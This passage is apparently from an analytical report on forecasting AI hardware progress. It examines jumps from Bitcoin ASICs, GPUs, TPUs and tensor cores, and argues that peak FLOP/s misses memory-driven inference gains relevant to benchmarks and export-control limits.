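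The table gives the energy per billion hashes, calculated from Taylor's figures for speed and power. The CPU figure uses Intel's 130-watt rating. The dates are when miners first used each kind of hardware, and some of the example chips came out later.

| Hardware | First used | Joules per billion hashes | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (Intel Core i7-990X) | January 2009 | about 3,900 | |
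| GPU (AMD 7970) | Autumn 2010 | about 300 | 13-fold |
| FPGA (four-chip board) | June 2011 | 45 to 70 | 4 to 7-fold |
| ASIC, 130 nm | January 2013 | 7.6 | 6 to 9-fold |
| ASIC, 55 nm | Mid-2013 | 0.8 | about 10-fold |
| ASIC, 16 nm | Mid-2015 | 0.07 to 0.1 | 8 to 11-fold |

Energy efficiency rose about 500-fold from the CPU to the first ASIC. If it had doubled every two years, that gain would have taken 18 years, but it took four. A trend fitted to CPUs, or later to GPUs, would not have predicted the jump.

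The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point, though. IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin* reports an estimate that modern ASICs need a millionth of the energy of a 2009 CPU, but the table implies a factor of 40,000 to 56,000. The difference comes partly from newer ASICs and partly from the choice of CPU. The i7-990X was a fast six-core chip running well-tuned code at 33 million hashes per second, while Taylor gives a total of about 7 million for four to eight ordinary cores in 2009. Taylor's own figures don't quite agree either. The article puts the best 16-nanometre chips at 8,000 times the efficiency of GPU miners, but its figures for individual machines give about 4,000.

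Buyers didn't get the whole gain. At $450 for 675 million hashes per second, the AMD GPU cost about $670 per billion hashes per second. The start-up Avalon sold its first ASIC machines for $1,299 each, or about $20 per billion hashes per second, a 34-fold improvement. By late March 2013 it was charging about $5,500 for each machine, and the improvement over the GPU had shrunk to eightfold. Demand was so strong that the seller could keep most of the benefit. Forecasters tracking price-performance and those tracking energy per hash would both have been right, but the first group would have seen a much smaller jump.

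Changes in bitcoin mining hardware came with some warning. CoinDesk (2020) dates the first big change to shortly after bitcoins acquired a market value, so that value was an early sign. Companies also announced ASICs before delivering them. In June 2012, Butterfly Labs took orders for machines that it promised would mine 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs. A rival, ASICMiner, was set up the following month, explained its plans on a public forum and had machines mining by mid-February 2013. Butterfly Labs shipped late because its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, and it took nearly a year to clear its backlog. Someone reading the forums could have known that a large jump was coming within a year or so, but would probably have expected it from the wrong company.

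### How much came from the design and how much from the transistors

After the ASICs arrived, their energy use per hash fell about a hundredfold in two and a half years. *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) explains why this apparently steeper trend didn't last.

They split the improvement between two chips into two factors:

total gain = gain from physical properties × chip specialisation return

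The physical part is what better manufacturing would have delivered anyway: more transistors, which also switch faster and use less energy. The specialisation return is whatever remains, and it reflects how well the designers and programmers used the transistors they had. To estimate the physical part, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted this formula:

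number of transistors = 4.99 × 10⁹ × (chip area ÷ process size²)^0.877

Area is in square millimetres and process size in nanometres. The exponent is below 1 because designers find it harder to use all the space on a large chip. The model then accounts for power limits, since running all the transistors at once could overheat the chip. In one example, a very large 5-nanometre chip could do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45-nanometre one, but a limit of 800 watts reduces this to about 300 times.

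Among Bitcoin ASICs, performance per unit of chip area rose 510-fold between the first 130-nanometre chips and those of 2016. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a factor of 307 to better transistors and only 1.7 to better design, with no improvement in design over the last two years of that period. By contrast, the first ASIC had about 1,000 times the performance per area of the baseline CPU, since the total gain over the history of mining was about 600,000-fold and only roughly 600-fold of that came after the first ASIC. The first ASIC also needed only a fortieth of the energy of AMD's 28-nanometre GPU, despite being made on a process about ten years older.

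The rapid improvement that followed came mostly from catching up with existing manufacturing technology. The first ASIC makers had little money and used cheap, old manufacturing processes. Once the chips proved profitable, investors paid for newer processes, and the industry went from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months. A forecaster who fitted a trend to those months would have greatly overestimated later growth. By mid-2015, miners were using 16-nanometre chips, close to the best anyone could make, and after that they had to wait for new processes like everyone else.

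Newer transistors didn't always make chips more efficient. BitFury's 55-nanometre chip used 0.8 joules per billion hashes in mid-2013, while the newer 28-nanometre machines from HashFast and CoinTerra used more than 1.1. Both companies went out of business. Good design could more than make up for an older manufacturing process, but only by a small factor.

Other kinds of chip show a similar pattern. The best video decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast even though their specialisation return fell. Across several GPU generations, frame rates in games rose by a factor of 13 to 16, while specialisation return rose by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. The first GPU design on a new process tended to have a lower return than its predecessor, and later designs recovered the loss.

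Neural networks were a partial exception. On FPGAs, one image recognition network ran up to 24 times as fast after a few years of work, and another about nine times. Specialisation return improved by as much as sixfold among these designs, although the fastest were fast mainly because they used more of the chip. Researchers were still finding new ways to do the calculation, whereas Bitcoin mining leaves little room for that because the hash function never changes. SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, has published the same explanation, calling mining a confined domain where designs have barely changed apart from a few one-time optimisations.

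Forecasters have reason to expect new architectures to change the level of the trend more often than its slope. A specialised design removes waste, but the amount it can remove is limited. After that, its progress depends on better transistors, which competing chip companies get from the same few factories.

This evidence has two limits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected a ceiling for each kind of chip by assuming that transistors would stop improving at 5 nanometres. Manufacturers have since gone further, so the ceilings were too low. The study's GPU results also come from games run on chips released no later than 2017, so they don't measure the effect of Nvidia designing its GPUs around neural networks.

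### Neural networks on GPUs: 70 times faster or 2.5?

Researchers disagreed from the start about the size of the jump from CPUs to GPUs. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported a headline speed-up of about 70 times. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) found an average of 2.5 times. Both teams used Nvidia's GTX 280 GPU.

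Raina and colleagues trained a simple kind of neural network on a million examples, using either the GPU or a two-core CPU. They measured these times:

| Size of network (input × hidden units) | CPU, seconds | GPU, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

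Judging by the team's timings, most of the increase in the GPU's speed-up over the CPU, from 16 to 73, came from the CPU slowing down on the largest network. The team instead credited the GPU's greater efficiency with big matrices. The largest network has about 11 times as many weights as the 1,024 × 4,096 one. The GPU took 9.4 times as long to train it, roughly in proportion, but the CPU took 42 times as long. If the CPU's time had grown in proportion to the weights, the speed-up would have been about 19. It isn't clear why the CPU did so badly, since the team used a well-regarded library of matrix routines and chose the faster of two.

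Lee and colleagues at Intel compared the GPU with a newer four-core CPU, the Core i7-960, on 14 kinds of calculation, with code tuned for both chips. The GPU was 14.9 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use its graphics circuits, but slower than the CPU at sorting and at one step of simulating physics. They argued that many earlier studies had compared carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code, or a powerful GPU with a laptop processor.

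AI spends most of its time multiplying matrices, a task on which the GPU reached 364 billion FLOP/s and the CPU 94 billion. That ratio of 3.9 is more relevant to AI than the average of 2.5. These numbers also help reconcile the two papers. Training Raina's network takes about five matrix multiplications per update, so the largest network needed roughly 450 trillion operations for a million examples. The GPU therefore ran at about 260 billion FLOP/s and the old CPU at under 4 billion. If Intel's newer CPU had sustained 94 billion throughout, the GPU would have been only about three times as fast. The speed-up of 73 was therefore mostly due to the older CPU's poor performance on that program.

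Intel had an obvious interest in the result. The blogger mrb objected that Intel had tested a GPU from June 2008, by then two generations old, against a recent CPU, and had ignored AMD's faster GPUs. The complaint is fair, because a current GPU would have widened the gap. But Lee and colleagues also left out the time needed to move data to and from the GPU, which made the GPU look faster. There was also evidence from outside Intel. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, pointed to a Georgia Tech paper on the limits of GPU acceleration, which also compared the two kinds of chip on typical computations.

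The dispute looks smaller when the speedups are converted into years of progress. At the rate Nordhaus found for 1995 to 2006, 1.84-fold a year, a 2.5-fold speedup equals 1.5 years of progress, 3.9-fold equals 2.2 years and 73-fold equals seven years. The 3.9-fold figure, for matrix multiplication, seems the best guide to the hardware itself, and two years of progress is barely a step-change. Someone extrapolating from CPUs in 2008 would have slightly underestimated what a well-programmed chip could do.

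Forecasts based on CPUs would have been much further off on what AI researchers could do in practice, because researchers don't always have well-tuned CPU code and large numbers of CPUs are hard to coordinate. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) described training a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* described training networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. The software and the links between machines had also changed, so this isn't a clean comparison of chips. But needing only three machines put this kind of training within reach of more laboratories, which probably mattered more to AI than any benchmark result.

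The move to GPUs probably did not change the slope of the price-performance trend. Epoch AI's data show that GPU price-performance in 32-bit arithmetic improved by a factor of about 1.33 a year from 2006 to 2021, more slowly than computers in general had improved before then. CPU progress also slowed, so GPUs may still have improved faster than CPUs, but these data give no sign that moving to GPUs permanently sped up progress in computing.

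A forecaster could have anticipated the move to GPUs years before they became standard in AI around 2012, because early signs of the change were common. Raina and colleagues cite a neural network that ran on a GPU in 2006, and Lee and colleagues list published claims of speed-ups from 10 to 1,000 times. But a forecaster who believed the typical claim would have overestimated the hardware gain by a factor of ten or more, a worse error than ignoring GPUs altogether.

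### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google estimated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data centres. It had considered special chips since 2006 but had always had enough spare computing capacity to do without them. After the estimate, it set out to build a chip for running neural networks with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. The team designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017).

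The TPU ran Google's own workloads 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU it was compared with, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The speed of AI chips at 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024). At that rate, a jump in speed as large as the TPU's would take nine to eleven years. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) put the jump at seven years, or three generations of chips.

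Better transistors can't explain any of the gain over the GPU, because both chips used a 28-nanometre process. Much of the gain came from the number format. The TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, which Jouppi and colleagues note can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. The TPU could therefore fit 65,536 multipliers on a fairly small chip. It also left out most of the circuits that let a CPU or GPU run any program, so control circuits took up just 2% of its area. Its predictable response times also helped, because Google's users were waiting for answers. GPUs couldn't collect requests into large batches while users waited, so they sat partly idle.

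The size of the jump also depends on which chip the TPU is compared with. Google used Nvidia's K80, which had no fast 8-bit mode and which TOP500's *Google Reveals Technical Specs and Business Rationale for TPU Processor* describes as a chip for scientific computing and training, not for running finished networks. Each K80 card holds two processors, and Google gave most of its results per processor. Google also turned off the card's speed-boosting mode to limit heat, which left each processor with a peak of 2.8 trillion operations per second, against the TPU's 92 trillion. It ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because their internal memory lacked error correction. These choices were reasonable for a company buying hardware in 2015, but they make the K80 a poor measure of what GPUs could do.

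Nvidia released a GPU with an 8-bit mode, the P40, in 2016. The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* gives its peak as 47 trillion operations per second at 250 watts. In little more than a year, the TPU's lead in peak speed fell from 33-fold to twofold, or from over eleven years of the trend to about two. Nvidia claimed that the P40 ran neural networks 26 times as fast as its older chips, from which HEXUS calculated that it was twice as fast as the TPU. Google's paper acknowledged the P40's peak speed, but Google didn't know how much of it was usable within its response-time limits. The TPU still had over six times the P40's peak operations per watt.

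Memory bandwidth limited the TPU's speed on most of its work. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the chip had to use each byte of weights in about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps to reach its peak speed. The networks that made up 61% of its work used each byte in 200 steps at most, so they could not exceed about 15% of that peak. Giving the TPU the same memory as the K80 would have roughly tripled its measured speed.

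Google had been running TPUs for about a year before it announced them in 2016, and it published the details in 2017. Outsiders had no warning, and following the chip industry closely would not have helped, though they could perhaps have guessed that a company facing a doubling of its data centres would try something. Bitcoin's ASIC makers had to advertise because they needed their customers' money to build the chips, but a company that builds chips for its own use and can pay for them has good reasons to keep quiet. Because Google built TPUs for its own use, the surprise was limited to its data centres.

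### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

Nvidia then put the TPU's main idea, a dedicated unit for multiplying matrices, into its own GPUs. Its P100 of 2016 had a peak of about 21 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The V100 of 2017, the first GPU with tensor cores, had a peak of about 125 trillion. That sixfold gain took about one year, whereas it would have taken nearly six at Rahman's rate of 36% a year. Memory bandwidth rose by only about a quarter between the two chips, so programs limited by bandwidth gained far less.

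This jump happened within GPUs, the dominant class of chip, but the 2022 projection of GPU performance left it out. Separate forecasts for each architecture wouldn't have helped much unless whoever forecast TPUs had also considered whether Nvidia would copy their design.

Developers also take time to adopt a new number format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable AI models released since 2008 and identifies the training format of 272. Each of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, gained some early users in its first two years, was used to train half of new models by about year three, and became the default within five years. If 8-bit training follows the same pattern, it will be standard by about 2028.

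Because of this delay, a sudden jump in chip speed raises actual training speed gradually. If a new format makes training six times as fast and developers adopt it evenly over five years, average training speed grows by an extra 43% a year for those five years and then returns to its old growth rate. A forecaster measuring chips would see a jump in 2017, while one measuring how fast people actually trained models would see a long period of faster growth with no clear start, and might well mistake it for a permanent change.

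The delay also means forecasters get several years' notice, more than they had with any other change here once the hardware was on sale. But the adoption figures come from only two completed cycles, and only from models whose developers published enough detail. Epoch AI found that early adopters tend to be among the largest models of their year, so a new format's share of computing power probably grows faster than its share of models. Someone forecasting total computing power can therefore expect less than three years' notice.

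### Levels, slopes and where the line is drawn

| Change | Earlier trend, per year | Jump in years of that trend | Would the old trend have missed it? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector processors to microprocessors | 1.36-fold | About 9 by 1997 | Yes | Several years |
| Bitcoin, CPU to first ASIC | About 1.4-fold | About 18 | Yes, by a huge margin | Months for the ASIC |
| CPU to GPU | 1.84-fold | About 2 (claims up to 7) | Only slightly, for tuned code | Years, mostly exaggerated |
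| GPU to TPU | 1.36-fold | 9 to 11 against the K80, about 2 against the P40 | Yes, within Google | None |
| Tensor cores | 1.36-fold | About 6 | Yes, even though it was a GPU trend | The TPU, announced a year before |

Only the supercomputers show a lasting change of slope. It lasted because the new design allowed the number of processors in a machine to keep growing, and it faded when that became harder. Bitcoin's ASICs brought the clearest change of level, though a couple of years of catching up looked like a new slope. The GPU brought a smaller change of level in the hardware, but a larger one for researchers who had no other way to get so much computing power.

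The TPU and tensor cores count as jumps only if the paradigm is defined narrowly. The TPU was a decade ahead of the K80, but if GPUs and TPUs are treated as one class, it was only a year or two ahead of the rest. Tensor cores stand out from one GPU generation to the next but are barely visible in the long trend fitted to Nvidia's GPUs since 2007. Similarly, the 1997 change in the supercomputer trend does not appear in Nordhaus's series, which counts everything since the 1970s as microprocessors. Bitcoin is the only case where the jump remains under a broad definition, since a single series covering every kind of mining hardware still rises 500-fold in four years.

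This is some support for extrapolation, but a trend drawn across a broad class of chips works in hindsight, once the forecaster knows that other chips in the class adopted the new idea. In 2015 nobody could be sure that Nvidia would catch up with the TPU so quickly. A broad trend would also have been useless to a competitor that wanted to know what Google could do that year.

These cases are also all famous successes. Intel's attempt at a GPU in the same period, Larrabee, ran late and never competed with Nvidia's, and histories of jumps omit it. A forecaster who raised the odds of a jump whenever a promising design appeared would have been wrong about many designs that have since been forgotten.

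Bitcoin mining is probably a poor guide to how much a new architecture could improve the arithmetic on today's AI chips. GPUs in 2012 had no circuits made for mining, whereas GPUs now devote much of their area to multiplying matrices, so a rival has less waste to remove. The catching-up effect is more relevant. Groq made its first chip on a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind the H100's, and a designer in that position can improve very fast for a generation or two just by moving to a newer process. A forecaster who fits a separate trend to such a chip should first remove the gain from better transistors. Otherwise the forecast will extend a rate of improvement that ends once the designer reaches the newest process.

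## Whether peak operations per second register the gains that matter

A forecaster can follow the right chips and still miss a jump that peak FLOP/s doesn't show. Nvidia's H200 is a simple example.

### Two chips with the same peak

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth for the H200, against 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and the H200's is the same. Both chips therefore count as exactly one H100-equivalent and have the same TPP.

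Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each. During decode for a single user, the chip performs two operations for every byte it fetches, so the roofline formula gives:

H100: 3.35 trillion bytes per second × 2 = 6.7 trillion FLOP/s

H200: 4.8 trillion bytes per second × 2 = 9.6 trillion FLOP/s

The H200 can generate at most 69 tokens per second, 43% more than the other chip's 48. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so even at these rates both chips use less than half a percent of their peak operations per second.

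With more users, memory size matters too, because their key-value caches have to fit in the space the weights leave free, which is 10 GB on the H100 and 71 GB on the H200. If each cache takes up 1 GB, the H100 can serve 10 users at once and the H200 can serve 71. To generate one token for each user, the chip has to read its whole memory, which it can do 42 times a second on the H100 and 34 times on the H200. The H200 therefore produces almost six times as many tokens per second in total.

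| | H100 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit performance, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 1,979 | 1.0 |
| One user on one chip, tokens per second | 48 | 69 | 1.4 |
| As many users as fit on one chip, tokens per second | 420 | 2,400 | 5.8 |
| As many users as fit on eight chips, tokens per second | 24,000 | 36,000 | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that eight chips share one copy of the weights. The weights then take up little of the total memory, so most of the H200's advantage disappears. All of these figures are upper limits that ignore traffic between chips. Even so, a forecaster who counted H100-equivalents would have recorded the H200 as no progress.

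### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes memory into account and estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while running AI agents. Because an agent adds a little to a long history at each step, the modelled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and only about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The index is calculated from the chip's arithmetic rate, the size and bandwidth of its memory, the speed of its links to other chips, and its support for short number formats.

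In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total inference capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia GPUs that followed Hopper (the H100 and H200). By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of inference capacity but only 50% of peak performance. They therefore provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per unit of peak performance as the other chips did on average.

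Epoch AI rates a GB300, the later version of Blackwell, at eight times an H200, although its peak 8-bit performance is only about 2.5 times as high. Its memory is about 1.7 times as fast, and storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data it has to read. Together, these would make decode about 3.3 times as fast. The rest of the eightfold gain probably comes from its larger memory and from links that join 72 GPUs instead of eight.

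At 1.6-fold growth a year, a 2.5-fold gain takes two years and an eightfold gain takes 4.4 years. Nvidia shipped the GB300 a little over a year after the H200, so the 2.5-fold gain puts the new chip slightly ahead of the trend, while the eightfold gain puts it about three years ahead. But the 1.6-fold rate describes peak performance, and the index might have been rising faster than that before Blackwell.

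The jump looks more like a one-time increase than a lasting rise in the growth rate. Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, to raise capacity per GPU only about 2.2-fold. Sales are also growing more slowly than total capacity. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the total would eventually slow to 3.3-fold a year as well. A forecaster who assumed that the total would keep growing 4.6-fold a year would expect a 97-fold gain over three years, compared with 36-fold at the slower rate.

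The index is a modelled estimate that leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Better software might close much of that gap. 杨 (2026), in *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理*, reports that Nvidia's engineers made Kimi K3's decode 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the same GB300s by rewriting the code that runs on the chip. But if older chips fall short of their predicted throughput by a different factor, the eightfold ratio will be wrong.

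This jump happened entirely within the GPU class. Someone who followed only Nvidia's GPUs but measured them with the index would have recorded it, while someone who kept separate forecasts of peak FLOP/s for GPUs, Groq and Cerebras would have missed it. So it counts against peak FLOP/s as a unit much more than against the choice of chips. Shafiq and Biewer could reply that their profiles would have covered the jump, since they include memory and networks for GPUs as well as for newer designs. That's fair, but a forecaster could adopt that part of their proposal and still study only GPUs.

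### What happens on real systems

Several groups have started to measure how well chips run agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find the largest number of agents a system can serve per megawatt while answering each one at a minimum speed. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three speed targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, each with a limit on the wait for the first token.

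Artificial Analysis found what it called a step change from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia calculated from the results that at the fastest target a GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200. This comparison probably overstates the hardware gain. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 without the manufacturer's help and warned that the H200 might have more room to improve. The power figure also covers only the GPUs and their memory, leaving out the network, on which a 72-GPU system relies heavily.

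Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed 393 anonymised coding sessions from SemiAnalysis, with contexts of up to a million tokens. Their results show the effect of memory size expected from the H100 and H200 example. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but on DeepSeek V4 Pro it had room for about twice as much cache, roughly 43 million tokens against 22 million. With 384 sessions running at once, 91% of the text the B300 system needed was already in HBM. For the B200 system the figure was 73% with only 196 sessions, and much of the rest had to be fetched from slower memory. The two chips still gave similar performance for their total cost, with the B300 ahead mainly at high throughput.

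The H200 was surprisingly competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar when few sessions were running, but it fell behind at high throughput because it ran out of HBM. With Qwen3.5, a smaller model, the B300 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Nvidia claimed in an earlier announcement, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data*, that the GB300 performed up to 50 times better than Hopper.

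| Measure | Chips compared | Advantage of the newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance, both in 8-bit | GB300 and H200 | 2.5-fold |
| Peak performance, 4-bit against 8-bit | GB300 and H200 | about 7-fold |
| Inference Performance Index | GB300 and H200 | 8-fold |
| AgentX, Qwen3.5, per dollar | B300 and H100 | 12-fold |
| AgentPerf, fastest target, per megawatt | GB300 and H200 | up to 20-fold |
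| Nvidia's claim from InferenceX | GB300 and Hopper | up to 50-fold |

Much of this spread comes from the speed each test requires. In the single-chip example above, an H200 could give 10 users 60 tokens per second each, but an H100 couldn't reach that speed for even one user. The ratio of users served would be infinite, although the H200's memory is only 43% faster. A vendor that can choose the target speed can get almost any ratio by setting it near the older chip's limit.

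Context length also matters, because longer contexts favour chips with more memory. Requests average about 27,000 tokens in AgentPerf, and the median in AgentX's DeepSeek runs was 88,000, while Epoch AI's index uses 262,000. Blackwell would probably score lower on the index if Epoch AI had modelled shorter sessions.

Results for Vera Rubin are even further from the index. Nvidia (2026) reported that on MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, Vera Rubin produced over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 when running Kimi K3 at 50 or more tokens per second per user. The Rubin system produced 41,414 tokens per second from 32 GPUs, and the GB300 system produced 2,210 from 48. That is a 28-fold gain per GPU, whereas Epoch AI's model predicts a 2.2-fold gain.

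The new chip probably doesn't account for most of that. The GB300 system was handling only 48 requests, one for each GPU. Yet Nvidia's engineers had already obtained 842 tokens per second for a single user from 16 GB300s, according to 杨's report, so 50 tokens per second should be easy for the chip. The GB300 system could probably have served many more users with better software. That doesn't show that 2.2-fold is right either, and a test with both systems equally well tuned would be much better evidence.

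Software and networks can also change the same chip's measured speed. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens per second on Qwen3.5 in February and 3,660 in May, a 19-fold gain from three changes to open-source software. SemiAnalysis also measured a B200 at 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and at 4,130 in a rack of 72. A forecaster who plotted these measurements by date would find large jumps in months when no new chip came out.

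Peak FLOP/s at least stays the same after the chip is made. For forecasting, an index based on specifications seems a better compromise than either peak performance or raw test results, provided the forecaster checks it against real systems and tracks software separately.

### When peak performance ranks chips in the wrong order

Peak performance can also be misleading about which of two chips is the better buy. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis compared Amazon's Trainium3 with the GB300 for running the model GLM-5.3. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026) reports that Trainium3 has about 17% of the GB300's peak 4-bit performance and 60% of its memory bandwidth, but costs about 30% as much to own and run.

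Trainium3 therefore offers a little over half as much peak performance per dollar as the GB300, but twice as much bandwidth per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimated that a company selling tokens at the developer's listed price would earn a margin of 73.5% with Trainium3 and 53% with the GB300. A token would then cost 26.5% of its price to produce on Trainium3 and 47% on the GB300, so Trainium3 would produce about 1.8 times as many tokens per dollar. Bandwidth per dollar predicted this advantage fairly well, while peak performance per dollar wrongly favored the GB300.

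The estimate covers one model at one speed, 135 tokens per second per user, and the two chips ran different serving software. Trainium3 also did worse than the GB300 in some tests of prefill, where arithmetic matters more, so a buyer with long new inputs and short answers might do better to compare chips by peak performance. Trainium3 depends on HBM just as GPUs do, so here too the error came from measuring in peak operations per second and did not require a new class of architecture.

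### Why one operation isn't always worth another

FLOP/s is a flawed measure even of arithmetic alone, because an operation on short numbers takes less work than one on long numbers. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) points out that this hardly mattered for decades, because scientific computing mostly used 64-bit numbers. AI chips now support many number formats, and some manufacturers also include in their FLOP/s figures operations that a chip skips because one of the numbers is known to be zero.

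The choice of number format can affect conclusions about policy. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that the United States would have 21 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if China received no exported or smuggled ones. That figure counts Blackwell chips in 8-bit operations, and counting them in 4-bit operations raises it to 49 times.

Total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by bit length, corrects for differences in precision only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. It does on the B200, which performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit and 9,000 trillion in 4-bit, so its TPP is 36,000 either way. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed but reaches 13,500 trillion in 4-bit, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. It is 50% faster than the B200 if developers can use 4-bit numbers for the work in question, and no faster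 if they need 8-bit.

### Measuring information instead of operations

Hawkins and Vuduc propose to replace operations with information. They treat a computation as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and measure how much the output depends on the input:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

X is the input and Y is the output. H(Y) is the entropy of the output, the average number of bits needed to record which result occurred. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. In an ordinary digital chip, the input fully determines the output, so H(Y|X) is zero and the measure equals H(Y). In a noisy chip, such as one that calculates with analogue voltages, H(Y|X) is positive, which lowers the measure.

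If computing is measured by the information each operation yields, the result depends on the data. Suppose a chip checks which of two numbers is larger. If either answer is equally likely, each comparison yields one bit. If the first number is larger 99% of the time, each comparison yields only about 0.08 bits on average, though the chip does the same work. Two companies could run the same model on the same chips and record different amounts of computing because their users typed different text.

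To rate a chip independently of its data, Hawkins and Vuduc use its capacity, the largest value that any distribution of inputs could produce:

C = max I(X;Y)

Multiplying C by the number of operations per second gives a rate in bits per second. C is approximately the total bit length of an operation's inputs or of its outputs, whichever is smaller. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers yields at most 16 bits, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers at most 32, so a 16-bit multiplication counts twice as much as an 8-bit one. Hawkins and Vuduc acknowledge that this measure is nearly the same as TPP, and they see it as a principled reason for a rule that officials had reached by trial and error.

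For forecasting, the practical version of the measure therefore misses the same gains that TPP does. The arithmetic units of an H100 and an H200 have the same capacity, so the difference between the chips appears only in what Hawkins and Vuduc call information efficiency, the share of capacity that a program uses, which is much like utilisation. In the LessWrong discussion of *the case for fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, Hawkins similarly said that operations on chips with on-chip memory count in the same way, and that faster memory only brings those chips closer to their capacity. Hawkins and Vuduc also suggest treating each level of memory as a stage in the channel, and Hawkins mentioned unpublished work on a roofline measured in information. That version could be more useful to forecasters because it would show which stage limits a chip.

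The count also depends on what is treated as one operation. A thousand separate multiplications of 8-bit numbers count for up to 16,000 bits. If a chip multiplies the same thousand pairs and adds the products in a single step, with one 32-bit result, the formula counts at most 32 bits. AI chips differ in how much they combine into one step, so a common unit would need a rule for dividing up their work, which Hawkins and Vuduc don't give.

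In an earlier proposal, *Using Information Theory to Study the Efficiency and Capacity of Computers*, Ryabko (2010) calculated a computer's capacity from the time each instruction takes and the speed of each kind of memory. Hawkins and Vuduc object that counting instructions ignores how much information the data carry, so a wasteful number format would score as well as an efficient one.

### Limits written in the wrong unit

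The US government has faced this problem for decades. Hawkins and Vuduc describe how it adopted one measure of computing performance for export controls in 1991 and another, which emphasised 64-bit arithmetic, in 2006. They add that it introduced TPP in 2022 and soon revised it so that the bit length used was that of the inputs only.

Total processing performance (TPP) alone can be misleading even for an ordinary GPU. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak performance, but its 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth gives it a ceiling for single-user decode about 20% higher than the H100's. The January 2026 rule on case-by-case review addresses such chips by limiting DRAM bandwidth to below 6,500 GB/s as well as TPP to below 21,000. The H100 and H200 are within both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

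The bandwidth limit doesn't work for a chip without DRAM. Groq's first chip is further inside both limits than the H100, yet its memory has about 24 times the bandwidth. The B200 fails the test, although Groq 3 has about 19 times its bandwidth. This flaw matters less for Cerebras, because a whole wafer has so many arithmetic units that its TPP is far above the limit anyway.

Officials would probably do better to set limits for a whole system running a reference model, using both the size and the bandwidth of its memory. If they counted the bandwidth of all memory on a chip, nearly every AI chip would exceed the limit, because GPUs and TPUs have fast on-chip memory. If they counted only the memory that holds the model's weights, Groq's first chip would look far more capable than a B200, even though a buyer would need hundreds of Groq chips to hold a large model.

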